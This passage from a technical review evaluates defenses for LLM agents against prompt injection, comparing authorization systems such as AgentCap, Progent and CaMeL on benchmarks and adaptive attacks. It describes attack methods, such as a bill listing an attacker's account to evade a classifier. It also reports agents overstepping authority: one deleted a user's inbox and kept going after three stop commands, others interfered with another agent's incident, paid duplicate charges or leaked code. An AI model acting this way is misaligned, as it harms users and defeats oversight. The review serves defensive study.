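When one agent passes a token to another, the action and resource stay the same, the call budget and lifetime can't grow, and the remaining delegation depth must fall, so every chain of delegations ends. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the gateway checks every link back to the policy engine. In five small scenarios that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote to test the mechanisms, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session.

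Keeping the resource fixed makes the rule easy to check but limits how far an agent can narrow the authority it delegates. A supervising agent with permission to make bank transfers can allow a worker fewer transfers or less time. It can't use this rule to limit the worker to transfers to supplier S, though it could do so by adding a restriction to a macaroon.

### AgentCap results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked pairs, and on InjecAgent's 1,054 attack cases. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either benchmark.

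| Benchmark and model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentCap | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

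With AgentCap, utility under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of that of the undefended agents. The loss on AgentDojo was larger when there was no attack. GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with AgentCap, a drop of 7.2 percentage points, and GPT-4o completed three fewer.

Each condition was run only once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary by chance. Costa and colleagues ran their tests five times, and the banking utility of FIDES without policy checks varied by about 11 points either way. AgentCap's small changes in utility, including the slight gain for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, could therefore be partly noise, but the drops in attack success are much too large to be noise.

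Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same 949 pairs with GPT-4o. The two systems had matching attack success rates, but AgentCap kept more utility:

| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | 78.35% | 74.88% |
| Progent | 68.04% | 59.64% |

An attack success rate near 5% is well above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues measured. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two travel attacks that Progent's released code disables. These attacks make up 40 of the 949 pairs (4.2%), so they alone could explain most of the difference.

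The gap in utility is harder to interpret because the two systems got their rules in different ways. GPT-4o wrote Progent's rules during each task and often restricted arguments to the values it predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves, in advance, for these simulations. The gap may therefore reflect who wrote the rules more than how well each system enforces them.

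### What a score of zero means

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao took some sensible precautions. They finished the policies before the test runs, did not change them in response to the results, and included no rules that match particular attack text. But they wrote the policies from the benchmark's tool definitions and its descriptions of the user tasks, so they knew every legitimate request the agent would receive. No company knows this about its agent's future work. The utility scores therefore show how well a policy serves the tasks it was written for.

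The labels in the FIDES tests depended even more directly on the benchmark. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The results show what FIDES can do with correct labels, but a real company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

These zeros are still useful, because the tests would probably have exposed obvious bugs in an enforcement system that let calls through even with a perfect policy. The tests can't measure how often a policy's author will trust the wrong source or forget to protect an argument, since the author could see the test beforehand.

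AgentCap's results with GPT-4o suggest that such mistakes are common. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced the attacks that still succeeded to three causes. Some attacks only required the agent to write something misleading, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a value from a field that the policy's writers had forgotten to label. So even people who knew the benchmark well left gaps in the policies they wrote for it.

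GPT-5.4 ran behind the same policies, with the same gaps, and scored zero because none of the attacks got it to use those gaps. Its score therefore reflects the model's own resistance as well as the authorization check, and a different model or a more persuasive attack could change the result.

The number of test cases also makes the result of zero successful attacks look stronger than it is. If the 949 pairs were independent samples of the attacks an agent might face, zero successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. But the pairs contain only 35 different attacker goals. If each goal counts as one trial, the upper limit is about 8%. Even that limit assumes real attackers would choose similar goals and word them the same way.

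When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, they warned that it is very easy to build a weak defense that stops any particular attack, and they intended other researchers to keep adding new attacks. Narisetty and colleagues likewise argue that a fixed benchmark measures resistance to a known set of attacks, and that readers mistake this for resistance to attackers.

### What it would cost to write the policy elsewhere

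For AgentDojo, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to classify every tool by what it does and what it affects, and list the purposes it may serve. Where necessary, they also chose which arguments to protect and which parts of a tool's output to trust. They then added prerequisites and forbidden combinations. AgentDojo's 74 tools and its tasks stay the same from one run to the next, but a company would have to revisit its policy whenever it adds a tool, changes a data field or gives the agent a new kind of work.

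The rules can also conflict. With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 28 for eight permissions, 55 for 11 and 19,900 for 200. AgentCap includes a program that checks the pairs. In a sample customer service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to correct a similar pattern in their banking policy.

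Such a program can find rules that contradict each other, but it can't determine whether the company should trust a particular source. If the policy marks the notes field of a supplier database as trusted, and suppliers can edit that field, the policy is still consistent, but an attacker can use the field to get X approved.

Having a model write the rules saves work, but the Progent comparison suggests that it reduces utility somewhat, and someone still has to judge the expansions. Labels may sometimes be easier to automate. For example, Costa and colleagues suggest using the standard checks that mail servers make on a sender's address. They also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee. An injection that the classifier missed would then be in a trusted document.

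The effort required depends heavily on how much the agent is supposed to do. A company whose agent only reads invoices and pays suppliers has two tools to describe and probably already keeps a list of suppliers' accounts, so most of the work is deciding who may change that list. An office assistant that takes any request from any employee needs rules for email, files, calendars and everything else it can reach, and much of what it does can't be checked against anything like a supplier list.

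## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defense

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test every defense against the same attacks. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can keep trying until one works. Researchers therefore also test defenses against an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack in response to the defense or to earlier results. Adaptive attacks have broken many defenses that rely on the model's own judgment. Authorization outside the model has mostly held up better, but there have been few tests, and some results suggest the opposite.

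### Why fixed attacks mislead

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may have little to do with the defense. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against an undefended agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 0.3% of the attacks succeeded. Any defense added to that agent, even an ineffective one, would show an attack success rate near zero.

As Debenedetti and colleagues warned, a defense may also stop only the attacks in the test set and miss the same request in different words.

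An adaptive test can prove that a defense has a weakness, but even a defense that passes may be insecure, because the attacker in the test may have been weak. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, programs that label pictures and can be fooled by small changes to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defenses whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

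### Twelve defenses that broke

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model). Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their developers' tests. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and Nasr and colleagues checked them by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting the scoring.

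Two of the defenses are spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The more than 500 participants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

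The percentages don't show which of the twelve defenses is best, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defenses and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all.

The twelve defenses change the model's prompt, train it to resist attacks or filter text. As Ma and colleagues point out, none of them restricts the agent's actions from outside the model, so the study doesn't show that Progent or FIDES would fail in the same way. But it does show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a defense will stop attackers who adapt to it, and much of the evidence for Progent and FIDES is of this kind.

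### What the attacker can still change

An attacker can fool a classifier just by rewording an invoice. Rewording alone won't get past ordinary code that checks the payee against a supplier list, because the attacker's account still isn't on the list.

The attacker then needs another method of attack. Narisetty and colleagues want tests to cover labels that an attacker can influence, users whom an attacker can talk into approving an action, and side channels. If a language model writes or updates the rules, the attacker can also target that model. Some attacks may need only actions that the policy already allows.

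*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks never succeeded when the system enforced the right policy for each task. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three suites.

Checks with no model in them give an attacker less to exploit. ScopeGate allowed no unauthorized calls in its small adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed check on a chatbot's output kept its secrets from leaking over hundreds of rounds, while every defense that relied on the model broke. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for verifying prompt injection defenses.

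### A retest of Progent

Progent is a good target for an adaptive test because a language model writes and updates its rules. Its developers attacked that model themselves and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran their own version of this test, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired them with every attacker goal in the suite, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules. The table shows the average attack success rates.

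| Suite | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. Compared with the standard attack, it gained only about one success per run across the 72 pairs in banking and lost fewer than three across the 40 in Slack.

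The workspace suite can't be used to evaluate Progent, because the attacks there failed even without a defense. In the run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the model read the injected text but only answered the user's question. Without the workspace suite, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The 2.6% may be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defense. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording they aimed at the rule-updating model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They tried only one attack template on one weak model, and they didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions. Their three runs agreed closely but used the same tasks and attacks, so their agreement is little evidence of how Progent would do against a different attack. They also work for a company that builds its security tools on this kind of defense.

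In these tests, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent, and the share of user tasks it completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. That share did not drop on Banking tasks but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack tasks.

### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites, which together contain 389 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks. Their attacker doesn't know which defense is running and learns only how often each attempt succeeds. The attacker's small budget makes the test easier to repeat than the one by Nasr and colleagues, but also weaker.

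The table gives results for six of the defenses with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that is fairly easy to attack.

| Defense | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
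| DRIFT | A model plans the actions and checks departures from the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Code enforces rules that a model writes | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Code blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | A model writes a program from the user's request alone; code checks where each argument came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

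PIGuard went from a perfect score to 28.0%, and to 56.3% in the banking suite. One successful attack was a bill that listed the attacker's account as the payee. No sentence in it looked like an instruction, so PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid the bill.

Developers could train a classifier on the new attacks, but the attacker could then adapt to the retrained version. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL and ROPE gave the strongest protection. Both check where a value came from instead of looking for malicious text. Some of these researchers also developed ROPE.

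In this comparison, adaptive attacks did not succeed more often against Progent than the standard attack. Their success rate was slightly lower because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written attacks. A real attacker could reuse the standard attack, so 8.2% is the fairer figure. With three of the other models, adaptive attacks did a little better than the standard one. The largest increase was from 1.5% to 3.6%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are single runs, and Ma and colleagues don't treat such small differences as findings.

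The attack success rates for Progent may also be too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their attacks against a version in which a cheaper model wrote the rules, then measured success with GPT-4o writing them. An attacker who could develop attacks against the GPT-4o version might succeed more often.

### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the user left for outside content to decide. The table shows how often adaptive attacks succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. The examples are adapted to the invoice.

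| What the user specifies | Example | No defense | PIGuard | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | "Pay S $120" | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| The action, but not all its details | "Pay this invoice" | 60.5% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Neither | "Do everything on my to-do list" | 79.2% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

Attacks got past PIGuard more often as users specified less. The last row is based on only four user tasks and 24 attacked pairs, but Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern in two of the three suites of AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. In the third suite, attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time for every kind of request.

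Whether a sentence is an attack can depend entirely on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should treat the instruction as part of the content. But if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions, sending the report is what the user wants.

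This limits what any policy can do. Let f(c) be the action the user's request calls for when the outside content is c. A policy that someone writes before the agent reads the content, and that doesn't block legitimate work, has to satisfy:

```
allowed actions ⊇ { f(c) : c is content the user might plausibly receive }
```

For "pay S $120", the set on the right contains one payment. For "pay this invoice", it contains a payment to every account that a real invoice might name. For a to-do list, it contains almost everything the agent can do. An attacker who can write a plausible invoice or list item can choose an action that the policy already allows. The policy can exclude that action only by using other information, such as a supplier list, or by also refusing some legitimate requests.

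Progent's 8.3% on the most open requests seems to come largely from refusals. Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information for many of these tasks. This blocks both the attacker's action and any legitimate item on the list that would change something.

The refusals reduced task completion only a little on AgentDojo, where just four of the 57 user tasks leave the action open. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks leave the action open, so Progent must have blocked a lot of legitimate work on more specific requests too.

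Refusals didn't always work, either. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, five of the 24 adaptive attacks on the most open requests got past Progent, compared with one standard attack.

### Progent and CaMeL with a shell

The strongest contrary evidence comes from agents that work through a shell. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues gave agents realistic computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and configuring software. Each agent had a single tool, which ran one shell command per turn. They built versions of Progent and CaMeL for this setting and tested each on 200 task-attack pairs per model.

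| Model | Attack success: no defense | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no defense | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
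| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence interval overlapped with that of the undefended agent. The tenth was an increase, from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. This is hard to interpret because a spending limit cut short many of that model's runs in the main benchmark, which made the model look safer than it was. With samples of 200, a reduction of a few percentage points could go undetected, but not a sixfold reduction like the one in the Qwen2.5-7B test. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with utility results.

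The attacks in INFUSE were fixed and did not adapt to the defense, so the setting is a more likely reason for these results. In AgentDojo, an agent makes a payment by calling a named tool with a field for the payee, which a rule can easily check. A shell command has no such fields, and permission to run a Python script allows anything the script can do. Several of the attacks also involve small changes, such as a different version number, to project files that a bug-fixing agent needs permission to edit anyway.

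Nguyen and colleagues also changed the two defenses for the new setting. They kept Progent's rule format and still refused anything not explicitly allowed, but had to split shell commands into parts before checking them. The only part of CaMeL they kept was the principle of deriving the policy from the user's request; they left out its interpreter and its separate model for untrusted data. They limit their conclusions to these versions.

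For *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a comparison of several defenses, the researchers wrote Progent policies by hand for the three AgentDyn agents that the released policies didn't cover. Results for "Progent" can therefore come from tests of very different sets of rules.

Differences in scoring may also explain part of the disagreement. AgentDojo checks whether the money moved. For these two defenses, Nguyen and colleagues report the verdict of a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and counts an attack as successful if it influenced them. An attack can therefore count even if the defense blocks the harmful command the agent tries to run. The defenses may have prevented more harm than the table suggests, but this wouldn't explain the drop in completed tasks.

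Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did much better in INFUSE, where its two versions cut attack success by 55% and 74% compared with the models they were built from. But Nasr and colleagues included it among the twelve defenses they attacked, and Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks against it succeeded 96% of the time. A company that chose its defense from the INFUSE results alone could pick one that fails against adaptive attacks.

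### What CaMeL's protection costs

CaMeL has the best security results in these independent tests. With the five models Ma and colleagues used, attacks on it succeeded 0% to 1.8% of the time, and adaptive attacks did hardly any better than standard ones.

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defenses with GPT-5.6 Luna on 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace suite. No attack succeeded, even without a defense. They then had a model write a variant of each case in which the attack stayed on the user's topic and changed the details of an expected action instead of adding a new one. These variants succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL.

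Chang and colleagues did not adapt the variants to each defense, so their test covers less familiar attacks but not an adaptive attacker. The test is also small. The 2.5% is one success in 40, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions, let three attacks through.

The difference in usefulness was much larger. Under attack, the agent completed 27.5% of the user's tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. Ma and colleagues also found that, without an attack, agents completed 26% to 53% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% with no defense. In tests with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller drop, from 84% to 77%.

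The choice of model explains some of that gap. In the travel suite, CaMeL completed 10% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini but 70% with GPT-5.4-mini, the same as GPT-5.4-mini without a defense. A better model helped much less in the Slack suite, where CaMeL never completed more than 43% of tasks, while the undefended agents completed at least 76%.

CaMeL also needs detailed policies for each set of tools, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests. They cite AgentDyn's developers, who ran CaMeL on that benchmark with several models and found that no attack succeeded, but the agents didn't complete any tasks.

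## Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

An agent can do something its user never authorized even when nothing it reads is malicious. For example, a user might ask which invoices are due this week, and the agent might pay them. Filters for malicious text don't help because there is none to catch, but a check on the payment itself still works.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the runtime had to compress the conversation to fit it into the model's context, a step known as compaction. The agent began deleting her mail,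 and Yue believes it had lost her instruction during compaction.

Over the next three minutes, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the deletions by killing the processes there.

The lost instruction may not fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later told her that it remembered her rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence that the agent still had the rule in its context when it acted, since her question would have put the rule back there.

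Yue's rule was authorization state, but it existed only in the model's context. The simplest check would have been a credential that could read mail but not change it, which is all an agent needs to make suggestions. The mail service itself had to reject deletions, because the agent ran shell commands and might have been able to delete mail even with the delete tool hidden. If Yue later wanted the agent to carry out its suggestions, a gateway could have held each deletion until it found a stored approval for those messages. Compaction can't affect either check, because neither depends on the context. A gateway that held the mail credential could also have let Yue use her phone to cut off the agent's access to her mail.

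Other users have lost instructions in the same way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 28 of them, compaction had removed an instruction from the context, and in 38 the model ignored an instruction. A runtime could restore the user's instructions after each compaction, but the model might still ignore them. A better model might stop ignoring instructions, but it couldn't follow one that was no longer in its context. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the reports. The reports show how agents fail but not how often, because people chose which incidents to publish.

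### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They define an agent's authority as the scope its user grants in a natural-language instruction. For each task, they recorded the instruction, the results that would complete it, and one or more specific actions outside the granted scope. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any of those actions, whether or not this causes harm.

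In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it exceeds its authority by also posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

The benchmark has 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel, healthcare and office work. Zhang and colleagues based them on 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. They ran every task in three runtimes with four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), each at low and high reasoning effort. These 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them.

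| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Best and worst combinations | 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 26.6% (GLM 5.3) |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm, or would not | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious text in the task, or only ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

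The 19.2% figure includes 118 tasks that contain malicious text, so it is not purely attacker-free. But in 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an unrelated item that also seemed to need attention. The difference between harmful and harmless actions was small enough to be due to chance.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less, but this doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement. The user was simulated by a language model that reliably refused anything outside the task, which real users often fail to do.

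None of the conditions enforced limits outside the model. Zhang and colleagues left the forbidden actions available to see whether the agent would take them. Their results therefore show how often the agent took forbidden actions, but not how well an external check would have stopped them. A check could easily distinguish reading a forum from posting on it, but it would be harder to enforce the limits of a request to send someone the dates of a series of shows. In one run, the agent also sent the venues and ticket tiers. A human reviewer judged that this went too far, but the model used to judge the runs did not.

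*SNARE* (2026) reports that coding agents overstepped their authority on 19.51% of harmless tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, but did so 17.1% of the time without that statement. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal while they remain in the context. The similarity between 19.51% and 17.1% means little, because both studies used tasks designed to tempt an agent to overstep. Ordinary work may contain far fewer such temptations.

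### Enforcing the scope of a task

Kanchi (2026) tested an external check in *Permitted but Unauthorized*. Two agents shared a queue of security incidents, and each was responsible for one incident with a deadline. The system let them change each other's incidents, although their instructions did not assign them that work. Both needed the same slot to resolve their incidents, so an agent could improve its chances of getting it by lowering the priority of the other agent's incident.

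Without a check, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other incident in 27 of 40 runs, and those running DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 of 40. Kanchi then added a reference monitor that refused any action on an incident not assigned to the caller. Interference necessarily fell to zero, because the monitor blocked exactly what the test counted. The more useful result is that missed deadlines for the other agent fell from 15 and 14 to zero, and both agents finished their work in every run.

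An agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to move ahead in the queue. It was allowed to set that severity, so the monitor let the change through. This happened in three of the 120 monitored runs and caused no missed deadlines. To prevent it, a check would need independent evidence of the incident's severity.

### Permitted payments that waste money

An agent that exaggerates an incident's severity misuses its authority rather than exceeding it. Suppose a company lets its agent pay supplier S up to $500. The agent exceeds its authority if it pays account X instead. If it pays S twice for the same $120 invoice, it may still be within its authority, but the company loses $120.

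*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested this second kind of error. It gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, using real payments in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent had to answer a question and file an expense report. The test did include adversaries, since some sellers were dishonest, but they mostly asked for bad payments that the agent had the authority to make.

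Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra made no payment or budget errors and passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks. GPT-6 Luna passed 36. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent did so in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

In one task, Sonnet and Opus had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010. Opus passed and Sonnet failed, even though Sonnet spent less in total. A client might reasonably prefer the cheaper outcome here, but not an agent that pays whenever a seller repeats a charge. The budget couldn't prevent Sonnet's error because the repeat payment fit within it.

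The table shows the main cause of each of the 175 failed runs, out of 960, with a check that could catch it.

| Main cause | Failed runs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Paid twice | 55 | Compare the request with receipts for earlier purchases |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 | Compare the quote with the price list |
| Used an expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 | Check the expiry time and the list of approved sellers |
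| Relied on wrong, missing or untraceable data | 12 | Compare the delivery with the order; catches only some cases |
| Filed an incorrect expense report | 10 | Compare the report with the payment record |
| Gave a wrong final answer | 25 | None of these |
| Did not finish | 8 | None of these |

Receipt and price checks therefore address 110 of the 175 failures, or 63%. Chen and colleagues recommend making both checks before payment. They didn't test agents with the checks in place, but they used ordinary code to find these errors afterwards. A payment gateway with the same records could make similar comparisons before the payment goes through. The gateway would need a trustworthy price list, which many real sellers don't provide. It would also have to recognize legitimate repeat purchases, such as buying a new day's prices from the same source.

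Neither check can show whether a purchase was worthwhile. In a separate set of research questions, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same price data, but GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero.

These results come from one run of each task, with tiny payments. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to run the models, so it has a commercial interest in agents that spend money.

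### How often people approve

Companies often rely on a person to catch what automatic checks miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is better evidence of whether they review what it proposes.

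The best evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also using the results to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, a refusal rate this low suggests that asking users to approve every command is a poor safeguard against rare dangerous ones.

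Many users have stopped reading permission prompts or switched them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

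People did better when they had fewer requests and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Most of these participants allowed one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and may well have wanted it. They blocked about 68% of the other six.

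Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 39.6% of the unauthorized actions. Participants could have refused whole categories in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. They approved 133 of the 148 unauthorized actions that ran. The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomized one because Yan recruited some of this group later.

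Developers also shouldn't turn a history of approvals into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of preference. An agent that learned from them that a user always allows payments would be treating fatigue as authorization. Asking for approval is more useful for the few actions that only the user can decide on, such as a payment to a new account. An agent can also undermine approval by flooding the user with requests, but these figures show that ordinary use also wears people down.

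### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a language model review the agent's riskier actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts but points out that it still lets 11% through.

An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had misjudged the scope of the request in the same way. A fixed rule against overwriting that history wouldn't depend on interpreting the request, though it would also block the occasional user who wanted the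 history overwritten. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Whether better models make the checks unnecessary

The case for relying on better models has become stronger. In Kanchi's most tempting incident test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's work in nine of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did so in 100 runs across all conditions, although 20 of those runs never listed the tempting action. GPT-6 Astra refused every bad payment in the Agent Money Benchmark. A company using such a model might reasonably ask whether it still needs to maintain price lists and approval records.

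However, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how many tasks an agent completed and how often it overstepped. When the newer Claude models explained their refusals, they mostly cited harm and fairness, and cited whose work it was only about 28% of the time. They might therefore be less careful about overstepping that seems harmless or helpful, such as paying an invoice early.

These tests are also too small to rule out rare errors. Even if the runs were independent, zero failures in 100 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%. Even an agent that gets only one payment in 10,000 wrong will make about one mistake a year at a company that makes 10,000 payments a year. If the agent's bank key allows payments of any amount, that mistake could empty the account. A $500 limit on each payment would cap the loss at $500, while a better model would only make such mistakes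 less frequent. The company also needs a limit on total payments, because the model could misread a whole batch of invoices in the same way.

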